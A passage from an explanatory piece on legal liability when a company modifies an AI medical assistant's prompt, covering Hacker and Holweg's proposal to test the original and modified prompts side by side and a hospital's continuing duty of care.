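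A new manufacturer is liable only for defects connected with the part it modified. This rule is hard to apply to a prompt that can affect everything the assistant does. Hacker and Holweg suggest comparing the original with the modified version to find the cause of harmful output. The company could, for example, run a harmed patient's case 100 times with each prompt. If the assistant recognises the case as urgent 98 times with the original prompt and 30 times with the consultancy's, the new prompt is very probably the cause. If it recognises the case as urgent only 40 times even with the original prompt, both companies may be liable.

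A finding that nothing was substantially modified doesn't protect the hospital from liability either. Hacker and Holweg point out that anyone who customises an AI system can still be liable under national law for failing to take reasonable care. They expect courts to use the AI Act's rules as a guide to what care requires. In a 2013 case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had a duty to act once it knew about defamatory search suggestions. By the same reasoning, a hospital that learned its prompt was causing the system to miss patients and kept using it could be liable, even if the prompt was only an input.
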